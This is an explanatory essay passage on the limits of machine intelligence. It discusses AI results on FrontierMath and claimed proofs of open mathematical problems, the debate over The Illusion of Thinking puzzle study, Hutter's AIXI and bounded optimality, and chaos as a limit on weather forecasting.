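FrontierMath is a set of very difficult, unpublished mathematical problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model, solved six of the 48 problems (13%) in Tier 4, the hardest level. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98% for the model OpenAI began releasing in September 2026.

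The scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI has corrected faulty problems over time and OpenAI reported its figure itself. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions. That access doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the ones OpenAI hadn't seen.

When GPT-5 was new, Epoch AI estimated that all the models it had tested, even if run many times, would together solve less than 70% of FrontierMath. The estimate may well have been right about those models, but it couldn't be used to predict what later ones could do.

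FrontierMath problems have known answers, so open questions are a better test of Dean and Naibo's prediction. But claims that AI has solved an open question need careful checking. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found solutions in existing papers that the keeper of the problem list had missed.

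The claims of 2026 are much more substantial. On September 8 OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem. Its model worked on the problem for about 88 hours, and formalising and checking the result took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof does not match the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, allege that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. If they are right,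 the model did less of the work than it appeared to.

On October 6, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger collection from the same unreleased model, containing 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published what it judged significant. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but the group has not endorsed the results.

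Many of these results remain unverified. About 42% of the main ones have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Experts cannot easily check the proofs by reading them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

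The lack of a Lean proof is only weak evidence that a result is wrong, because formalising a proof can be an enormous job. Epoch AI gives the example of an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised. Even with a Lean proof, people still have to check that the formal statement is the one they care about.

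On October 26 OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. A committee of five physicists accepted the proof on November 10 after checking that its Lean version matched the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. But the mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official statement of the prize problem specifically excludes this weak kind of existence proof.

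### What is left of the prediction

If the Navier–Stokes result alone holds up, a machine has resolved a question from Dean and Naibo's list two years after they wrote. Their idea about which kinds of statement a machine can settle also looks doubtful. One of the October manuscripts claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros where the real part exceeds 7/8, a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis. That region is infinite, so nobody could prove this by checking points one at a time.

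A defender could reply that the model may have worked by brute force, searching through possible proofs instead of possible examples. Dean and Naibo themselves note that such a search can in principle find a proof of any provable statement. OpenAI has published summaries of only some of the model's reasoning, so outsiders can't tell how much trial and error was involved. But if such a search can settle famous problems, we can no longer use the label "brute force" to tell which problems are out of reach.

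The defender's better reply is that mathematics is still hard. OpenAI's October release solved none of the five Millennium Prize problems still open, and the company published no results for most of the 4,000 problems. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to release the list of failures, which would be valuable here because a list of successes can't show whether the model fails on the problems we would expect from complexity theory. Mathematicians can also keep inventing harder questions forever. So finding proofs may be inherently difficult even if AI has made it much easier to find the ones mathematicians wanted.

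Some of the claimed results are about computational difficulty. *OpenAI Math* (2026), a catalogue of the October manuscripts in computer science, includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. If correct, the proof establishes how close a fast method can come to the best answer for many NP-hard problems, assuming P ≠ NP. On November 23 OpenAI and Anthropic each released a proof that certain algebraic calculations have no efficient method. This result, VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP but does not imply it. Anthropic's proof passed three independent computer checks, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) found no record of a full review by mathematicians.

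In October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the long-standing assumption that the standard kind of logical puzzle takes exponential time in the worst case. If the disproof is correct, some hard problems are easier than experts believed. The proof by Kisfaludi-Bak and colleagues that no method for straight-line tours can beat theirs would also lose its support, because it assumes a stronger version of the hypothesis. Many predictions from complexity theory depend on unproven assumptions like this one, which can turn out to be false even when experts find them plausible.

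### The Illusion of Thinking

Puzzles seemed to show the opposite. In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al.) reported that the best models of the time failed completely once simple puzzles became large enough. Landgrebe and Smith cite the study in their case against AGI.

The Apple researchers used four puzzles that they could make larger by adding pieces: the Tower of Hanoi, a checker-jumping puzzle, a river crossing and a block-restacking task. They compared reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before answering, with similar models that answer more directly. One pair was DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and another was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode. On small puzzles, the direct models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used less text. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, the accuracy of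 both fell to zero, though for the reasoning models this happened at somewhat larger sizes.

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, she moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. The shortest solution takes 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs and 1,023 for ten.

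The Tower of Hanoi is proven to take exponentially many moves, but the moves are easy to find, and a program of a few lines can print all 1,023 of them for a puzzle with ten disks. The number of moves measures the length of the answer and is a poor guide to how much thought the puzzle takes. The travelling salesman problem is difficult in a different way, because its answer is a short list of cities that may be very hard to find.

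*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes this objection and two others. Its acknowledgements credit the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, but its arguments don't depend on who wrote them. It argues that the tests confused the ability to reason with the ability to type out a long answer, because the models had to list every move within a limited space. In a preliminary trial, models did well when asked for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi instead of a list of moves. The comment also points out that some of the river crossings had no solution, because under the puzzle's rules six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three. The study counted the models' failures on these as errors.

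A long list of moves can easily go wrong. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others. It will write a perfect solution for five discs 73% of the time, for seven discs 28% of the time, and for ten discs about once in 29,000 attempts. On a graph this would look like a sudden collapse, although the model's accuracy on each move is unchanged. People writing out the 1,023 moves for ten discs by hand would make mistakes too, so a sensible person would write a program instead.

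But some of the study's findings don't fit this explanation. The models wrote out less reasoning as they approached the size at which they failed, even though they had room for more. Giving them the method for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disc tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing with three pairs, which has a solution in 11. Neither lack of space nor impossibility can explain the river-crossing failure. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had seen few examples of larger river crossings in training. If so, the model's experience with each type of puzzle predicted its failure better than the length of the solution did.

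Later tests support parts of both sides. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, and the models still had trouble at around eight discs. But when given only solvable river-crossing puzzles, the models solved some with more than 100 pairs. Meyerson and colleagues, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), broke the Tower of Hanoi into single moves and had several runs of a model vote on each one. Their system solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They used a small model, so the improvement came from how they organised the work. They also supplied the strategy, so the result shows that models can reliably carry out a very long plan, but it doesn't show whether they can come up with one.

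### What a complexity result can predict

Complexity theory does make some firm predictions about machines. No AI system will ever decide correctly, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. Some short statements have only enormously long proofs, and the answer to the question about coloured numbers, whose known proof takes up 200 terabytes, may be one of them. If a task requires 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, even a perfect agent needs time to make them.

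A mathematician can't use any of this to predict whether a machine will settle the problem she is working on. She would need a theory of how hard people's actual questions are, weighted by how likely people are to ask them. Dean and Naibo call for such a theory, but nobody has one. Without it, a machine's record on similar problems is better evidence than a theorem about all problems, provided the record includes the machine's failures.

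## AIXI: a perfect agent for every environment

An infinitely fast computer could play perfect chess and find the shortest route through any list of cities, but it couldn't drive a car through traffic, because nobody has defined exactly what driving well means or how traffic behaves. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) starts from this observation and mathematically defines AIXI, an agent that would do as well as possible in an environment it knows nothing about.

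AIXI gives "the best action" an exact meaning even when the agent is uncertain about everything. It is also uncomputable.

### Rewards and environments

In Hutter's framework, an agent and its environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime.

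Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter illustrate this with a coin game in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). In each round the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one head, which is correct half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent should eventually notice and change its guess.

An agent that knew all the probabilities could calculate its best policy (a rule that picks an action given everything seen so far) by working backwards, like the house seller. AIXI doesn't know these probabilities, so it considers every environment that a program could simulate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

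This is a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter give the example of an intelligence test that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, because the k-th number is 2k. But the formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 also fits all four numbers and gives 58 as the next. People choose 10 because its rule is simpler.

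### How AIXI chooses an action

In each round, AIXI does the following:

1. It lists every program that could be producing its environment.
2. It discards the programs that contradict what it has seen so far.
3. It gives each remaining program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length.
4. For every possible policy, it calculates the future reward under each remaining program, and adds up the results using the weights.
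5. It takes the next action of the policy with the highest total.

In symbols, the action in round k is

a<sub>k</sub> = arg max<sub>a</sub> max<sub>p</sub> Σ<sub>q</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup> V(p, q)

Here q is a program that fits the history, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The policy p must agree with the agent's past actions and take action a now. V(p, q) is the total reward that p would collect from q between now and the end of the agent's life. Σ adds up the results for all the programs, "max" picks the policy with the highest sum, and "arg max" picks the action that policy takes now.

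Each of these programs is deterministic, but together they can represent chance. If one program simulates a coin game with a list of tosses built in, other programs of equal length contain the other possible lists, and they all get equal weight.

Suppose a box has two buttons. Button A has always paid 50 cents, and AIXI has never pressed B. Only two programs fit this history, a 10-bit one in which B never pays and a 12-bit one in which B always pays a dollar. The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI acts as if B had a 20% chance of paying. With one round left, B is worth 20 cents on average, so AIXI presses A. With ten rounds left, pressing A every time earns $5. Trying B once and then staying with the better button earns $10 with a probability of 20% and $4.50 with a probability of 80%, which averages $5.60, so AIXI tries B.

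AIXI explores without anyone having to program curiosity into it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that it explores when it expects the information to increase its reward, and stops when it is sure enough.

### Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence

Legg and Hutter turned the same idea into a score for any agent:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

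Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence of the agent π. E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward cannot exceed 1, and μ is one of them. V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is π's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ, so simpler environments count for more. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition.

An agent can have a high score and still fail. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each, "Yes or no?" Anyone who says yes gets the note, so after a dozen rounds an intelligent player will keep saying yes. But the questioner plans to shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, because it was the best choice given what the player knew.

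Hutter gives an example in which no agent can be sure of doing well. The agent's first action is 0 or 1, and it determines every later reward. In one world, 1 leads to a reward in every round and 0 leads to none. In the other, this is reversed. The agent has to choose before it can learn which world it is in, so whatever it does, it fails completely in one of them. Similarly, a robot that has never run out of power may work perfectly until its battery dies, and by then it is too late to learn about recharging. Hutter concludes that such a robot cannot start from scratch and needs some built-in abilities, just as animals have reflexes and children have adults to protect them.

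AIXI is therefore optimal only on average. Genewein and colleagues state that other agents may get more reward in a particular environment, but none has a higher expected reward across all computable environments when simpler ones are given more weight. If "general" meant succeeding everywhere, even an agent with unlimited computing power would not qualify.

Some critics reject the idea of a single scale. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) illustrates the dispute with desert ants, which find their way home by tracking how far and in what direction they have walked. This method would fail badly in a forest, where landmarks matter more. Pluralists conclude that intelligence consists of different abilities suited to different settings, with no common measure. Realists reply that ants and forest animals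 are solving the same problem of finding a path, using different approximations. AGI doesn't depend on who is right, because a machine could handle the tasks people handle even if no single number measured its intelligence.

### What AIXI would cost to run

AIXI is uncomputable because it has to determine which programs fit its history. Some programs run for a long time without producing anything, and because of the halting problem, no general method can tell whether such a program is slow or stuck forever. A computer could use the programs that have finished and update its answer as more finish. Its estimates would improve, but no one could ever be sure how much weight the unfinished programs would add, or whether they would change the best action.

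Hutter also designed AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per round. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. A program could be chosen because its estimate was too high, so AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a certain length and keeps only the programs proved never to overestimate. In every round it runs all of these and takes the action proposed by the one with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that no program that meets these limits and passes this test gives a higher estimate than AIXItl does.

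AIXItl takes about t × 2<sup>l</sup> steps per round. A 100-bit program is only as long as 12 or 13 characters of text, but there are about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> strings of that length. Even if each took a single step, a computer performing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years to choose one action. The initial search for proofs would usually take even longer. Hutter says AIXItl could be run directly on toy problems at best.

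Approximations that need less computation give up most of this generality. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes one of them, MC-AIXI-CTW, which replaces the set of all programs with a family of prediction rules that use only a limited stretch of recent history. It also simulates a sample of possible futures instead of calculating them all. Joel Veness and colleagues, who developed it, showed that it could learn noughts and crosses, a very simple form of poker and a small version of Pac-Man without being told the rules.

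This is a long way from running a hospital ward, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has turned the theory into a practical, scalable method. They compare it to thermodynamics, which explains the limits of engines but not how to build one. They also suggest that training a large model to predict varied data roughly approximates the predictive half of AIXI, which might help explain why today's AI works, though they call this argument incomplete and inconclusive. AIXI is therefore weak evidence that AGI is possible. The fact that it can't be computed doesn't count against AGI, because people cope with a messy world without computing it.

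### How the choice of language matters

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Theorists often treated this as a detail, because a translator of fixed length can convert any program from one language to another. They were largely right about pure prediction. Someone predicting a fixed sequence sees the next item whether or not she guessed correctly, so a bad choice of language causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, and with a bad language it may never take the informative ones.

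Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that, for an agent that lives for a fixed number of rounds, a bad choice of language can make every policy optimal, even one that acts at random. In the language they constructed, the start of each program scrambles the agent's actions. For every program that rewards one course of action, another program of the same length rewards a different course equally. The prior, which is the set of weights the agent starts with, gives both programs the same weight, so all policies have the same average reward.

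Another example, the dogmatic prior, makes AIXI stick to an arbitrary policy because it expects eternal punishment for departing from it. Suppose that, in a bad language for the two-button box, the program in which pressing B ends payments forever is 10 bits long, while every program in which B pays a dollar is at least 30 bits long. If there is one program of each kind, the first has about a million times the weight of the second. AIXI will keep pressing A and never find out that it is wrong. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that prevents AIXItl from taking any action.

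Hutter had also argued in AIXI's favor that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that the same is true of every policy, so it doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that acts at random. They concluded that AIXI's optimality is relative to the choice of language. The intelligence measure has the same weakness. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure, although it welcomes judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments.

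Deliberate exploration can help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one hypothesis at random, with more likely hypotheses picked more often, and acts for a while as if it were true. Such an agent would eventually press B. But exploration is dangerous when some mistakes are permanent, and no choice of language removes that danger. So AIXI does not escape the No Free Lunch theorem, and needs initial assumptions that suit its world.

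### Planning when the agent sees only part of the state

Planning can be hard even for an agent that knows all the probabilities. If it can always see the full state of its environment, it can plan by working backwards from the end, which is manageable as long as there are not too many states. A nurse, however, sees a patient's temperature but not the infection causing it, so her best action may depend on everything she has observed so far.

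Suppose that in each round she chooses between two treatments and then gets one of two test results. A complete plan must include a treatment for every possible sequence of results. Five rounds require 31 choices, which allow more than two billion plans. Ten rounds require 1,023 choices, and the number of possible plans has 308 digits.

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that such planning is PSPACE-complete when the number of rounds is fixed in advance and no greater than the length of the problem's description. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. It includes everything in NP and probably much more. A PSPACE-complete problem is among the hardest in the class, so a fast method for this kind of planning would also give a fast method for the logical puzzles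 and route problems in NP.

Planning becomes uncomputable when the number of rounds has no limit. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no program can always determine whether some plan has more than a given chance of success. They also proved that no program can always approximate the best possible chance of success.

An agent can avoid this result by giving less weight to distant rewards. In Legg and Hutter's example, an agent values each reward at 95% of what it would be worth one round sooner. A reward of 0.7 is then worth about 0.42 if it is ten rounds away, and 0.004 if it is 100 rounds away. By looking far enough ahead, such an agent can get as close as it likes to the best plan's value while ignoring everything later, although the calculation may be far too slow to use. A nurse planning a single shift doesn't need this discounting, because the shift has a fixed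 end.

These results, like those on routes and diagnosis, concern the hardest cases, and they apply to any planner that works by computation. Genewein and colleagues list complexity among the real limits on even a superhuman AI, but add that approximate solutions often do well with far less computation than the worst case requires.

### The best program for a given machine

In 1995 Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard that takes the cost of thinking into account. Perfect rationality requires the best action at every moment. Bounded optimality requires the best program that a given machine can run:

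p* = arg max<sub>p ∈ P(M)</sub> V(p, M, E)

P(M) is the set of programs that can run on machine M, and V(p, M, E) is the average score when program p runs on M in environment E. The program's computing time affects its score, because the environment keeps running while the program computes.

Suppose, in an invented example, that a machine has to sort 60 parcels a minute. It can read a label quickly in half a second and get 90% of them right, or carefully in two seconds and get all of them right. Parcels it doesn't reach in time go unsorted. A perfectly rational agent would put all 60 parcels in the right place, but this machine can't. The possible programs do as follows:

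| Program | Time needed | Parcels correctly sorted in a minute, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Read every label carefully | 120 seconds | 30 |
| Read every label quickly | 30 seconds | 54 |
| Read 20 carefully and 40 quickly | 60 seconds | 56 |

If the machine has only these two ways of reading and can't tell in advance which labels are difficult, the mixed program is the best one for it. That program makes mistakes that careful reading would have avoided, but it does much better than the program that never makes a mistake. On a machine twice as fast, the best program would read every label carefully. AIXItl is a poor program by this standard, because it needs about 2<sup>l</sup> times as many steps to match programs that take t steps.

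A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must be as good as any other. A bounded-optimal program therefore exists even in a very messy environment, provided that the average score is well defined. Even if no agent can compute the best action, it doesn't follow that no agent can be rational. This doesn't show that AGI is possible, because the best program for a pocket calculator still can't do a nurse's job. The definition also gives no method for finding the best program. Russell and Subramanian proposed a looser standard, which a program meets if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it does as well as the best program does on the original machine.

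### What a general agent has to know

If computing the best action is unnecessary, could an agent also do without a model of its world and rely on good habits? Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that in certain conditions it could not. They assume an environment with these properties:

- it has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in;
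- the agent can get from any state to any other, and always has at least two actions;
- the probabilities that govern what happens next never change.

The agent receives goals that may have several steps, such as "visit the storeroom, then the workshop, then the office", or offer a choice between two such sequences. For every goal with up to n steps, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The number δ limits the agent's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best agent.

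The theorem states that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can work out the environment's probabilities. If an action really leads to a given state with probability P, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 for an agent that can handle goals of 11 steps, and about 0.02 for one that can handle 1,001 steps. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

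The proof works by giving the agent bets. Suppose a lever works 70% of the time, and the agent must pull it 100 times and choose between two goals, at most 40 successes or more than 40. A competent agent will choose more than 40. As the threshold rises, the agent will switch to the "at most" goal at around 70, which reveals the success rate its behaviour implies for the lever.

Richens and colleagues tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

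The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action. Such an agent can be optimal even if its choices reveal nothing about the environment's probabilities. This exception covers a thermostat, but not a general agent.

Richens and colleagues say that training a general agent is "extremely hard", at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, which is open, complex and unpredictable. They say that where nobody can learn such a model, an agent has no guarantee of success at long tasks and will have to keep learning as it acts. A pessimist could go further and use the theorem to argue that no general agent can exist because the real world is too messy to model accurately, but Richens and colleagues don't draw that conclusion.

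There are good reasons to think a messy world makes general intelligence hard rather than impossible. The theorem specifies what a general agent must know, but it doesn't show that the agent can't learn it. The agent's model can be incomplete, because an imperfect agent may know very little about rare events. The model also only needs to contain probabilities. An agent that knows a coin is fair has a perfect model of it, even though it can't predict the next toss. The best possible agent can't predict the toss either, so this doesn't count as regret. Richens and colleagues apply the limit to both natural and artificial agents, so the pessimist's argument would rule out people too.

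The theorem also assumes an environment far simpler than real life. A nurse can't see the full state of her patients, some of her mistakes are irreversible, and hospitals change. Richens and colleagues expect the constraints to be stronger in realistic environments, but they haven't proved it. They also say it is unclear what an agent would need to know about the things it cannot see.

### Can rewards represent a real environment?

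The philosopher Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe reject the framework behind AIXI altogether in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (2021). They claim that definitions like Legg and Hutter's are too weak to describe even the intelligence of an insect. They object that perception is active, as when a predator watches its prey and follows it through changing surroundings, and that the fixed symbol μ captures none of this. They also argue that adding up rewards step by step cannot reproduce the erratic rewards that a real animal such as a fruit fly experiences.

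The best reply is that μ is a fixed rule under which the situation can change, as the position does in a game of chess. In Legg and Hutter's framework, μ gives the probability of each observation and reward given the entire history, including the agent's actions. A predator turning its head is an action, and what it then sees is an observation. The prey can react, and the surroundings can change. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI's environments need not be stationary, and that the next event may depend on more than the current state.

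Hutter's framework also allows erratic rewards. A reward can depend on the whole history, so an environment can give nothing for a thousand rounds and then a large reward for a particular sequence of actions. Landgrebe and Smith stress that real processes are non-ergodic, which roughly means that watching one for a long time may not reveal a stable pattern. The framework can describe non-ergodic environments too, and it takes only two lines to describe Hutter's pair of worlds in which the first action determines everything.

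A related but harder objection is that AIXI needs its goals expressed as a single number. A fruit fly needs food, safety and a mate, and it may have no common scale for comparing them, as Simon suggested of his imaginary animal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function. This allows many more kinds of goal, but a utility function still puts every outcome on one scale, so the objection remains. It is a reason to doubt AIXI as a description of animals, but a machine could have human-level abilities without matching that description.

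The reply also assumes that the environment is computable. Legg and Hutter say there is no evidence against this, and Genewein and colleagues call it widely accepted but disputed. Landgrebe and Smith believe that living systems keep acquiring new variables, which no model with a fixed set of variables can follow. But a program can create new variables as it runs, so this alone does not put an environment outside AIXI's range.

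Landgrebe and Smith's more practical complaint is that nobody could supply suitable rewards for training a machine in a messy environment. AIXI shows that a reward-based description of such an environment can exist, but an engineer still has to find rewards that lead a machine with limited time and data to behave well. To support their complaint, Landgrebe and Smith observe that neural networks trained with rewards don't adapt to natural environments as well as ants or termites do when they colonise a house. That observation applies to the systems of 2021, and later systems could do better without any change to the mathematics.

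## Weather forecasting: what chaos puts out of reach

AIXI needs more computing power than anyone will ever have, but no amount of computing power can give a weather forecaster exact knowledge of the air today. Small errors in her starting data grow until the forecast is useless. This is called chaos, and in the argument from a messy world it is one reason why no agent can compute the best action.

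The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) describes the popular picture of chaos, in which a butterfly flaps its wings in Argentina and causes a tornado in Texas three weeks later. The tornado would not have formed in an otherwise identical world without the butterfly.

### Lorenz's two limits

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published three simple equations for a layer of fluid heated from below. They contain no randomness, so the same starting point always leads to the same future. But two starting points that differ very slightly soon lead to completely different futures.

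While errors in such a system are small, they keep doubling. If d is the doubling time, e the initial error and m the largest error a user will accept, the forecast stays useful for a time

T = d × log<sub>2</sub>(m / e)

If small errors double every two days, measurements ten times more accurate extend the forecast by 2 × log<sub>2</sub>10, or about 6.6 days. Another tenfold improvement adds only another 6.6 days. To gain a month, the forecaster would need measurements about 33,000 times more accurate.

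This rule makes long forecasts difficult, but it sets no final limit, because accurate enough measurements would allow a forecast of any length. But in 1969 Lorenz proposed that in a fluid with motions of many sizes, two almost identical states become as different as two randomly chosen ones within a fixed time, however small the initial difference. His 1963 equations could not show this, as Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* explains, because they don't describe how motions of different sizes interact. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows with many scales of motion*, the limit arises because errors double faster in smaller motions and spread from them to larger ones.

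An invented example shows why better instruments can extend a forecast only so far. Suppose errors take seven days to spread from weather systems 1,000 km across to those 2,000 km across, and each step down to systems half the size takes half as long. A forecaster whose improved instruments confine the initial errors to 500 km instead of 1,000 km gains three and a half days. Halving the scale again gains her less than two days, and halving it once more gains less than one. Because each gain is half the one before, the total stays below 14 days however precise her instruments become.

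Lorenz's result holds only if the small motions carry enough of the energy, and critics objected that his model used equations for two-dimensional flow. Detailed simulations now provide better evidence. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested ICON, a forecasting model that solves the equations of physics. They ran groups of five forecasts from nearly identical starting states and timed how long the forecasts took to drift apart by a set amount. The starting differences ranged from the size of today's measurement errors down to a thousandth of that. Cutting the differences to a tenth added time at the logarithmic rate. Further cuts added less and less, and the horizon levelled off at about 12 or 13 days.

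That figure depends on how much error a user will tolerate, and all the runs began on the same day in June 2021. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites other simulations in which errors stopped growing after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. Real forecasts today start with errors large enough for the logarithmic rule to apply, so better measurements still help.

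### Forecasting without a single path

Forecasters deal with chaos by making many forecasts at once. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs its physical model 50 times from slightly different starting states, producing a set of forecasts called an ensemble. If 35 of the 50 forecasts show rain in a town on Friday, the forecaster can put the chance of rain at about 70%.

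A probability is often enough for a good decision. A farmer who can protect a crop for $100, and would otherwise lose $1,000 if it rained, should protect it whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. If it stays dry, he will have wasted $100, but he still made the best choice given what anyone could have known. Forecasters can also test their probabilities by checking whether it rains on about 70% of the days they gave a 70% chance.

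The forecasts in an ensemble drift apart over time. Once they differ as much as the weather on randomly chosen days from the same season, the ensemble is no more useful than climatology, the record of past weather for that place and time of year. Averaging the forecasts cancels some of their random errors, so ensembles can keep some skill for up to about 23 days, according to a 2015 estimate that Vonich and Hakim cite.

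Weather averages can remain predictable much longer than the weather on a given day. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Chicago on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January, because the difference depends on sunlight and not on today's winds. Heninger and Johnson (2023) say in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that the statistics of relatively simple chaotic systems are often predictable when individual paths are not. They add that this fails if the statistics change unpredictably or depend on how the system started. Landgrebe and Smith raise a similar difficulty about non-ergodic processes.

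### Models that learn from past weather

Engineers build machine-learned weather models by training a neural network on about 40 years of reconstructed global weather. Given the state of the atmosphere at one moment, the network predicts the state some hours later, often six or 24, without solving the equations of physics. Feeding each prediction back into the network produces a longer forecast.

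Lorenz and others doubted that anyone could forecast well from past data, and one estimate was that about 10<sup>30</sup> years of data would be needed. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, point out that such estimates assumed a crude method: searching the archive for a day that closely matches today and copying what happened next. A neural network instead learns a smooth rule and can apply what it learned from a storm in one region to a similar storm elsewhere. The estimate may have been about right for the old method, but it greatly overstated how much data is needed to learn to forecast.

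ECMWF began using its own machine-learned model, AIFS, for regular forecasts on 25 February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that it beats the centre's physical model for the vast majority of variables and lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks). *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models run ten thousand to a hundred thousand times faster than physical ones.

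ECMWF also has an ensemble version, AIFS-ENS. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) compares ensembles on a scale where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than climatology. AIFS-ENS led at every lead time from six hours to 15 days, but chaos still limits forecasts from better models. By day 15, the simpler AI ensembles in the comparison had fallen close to zero, and one was slightly below it.

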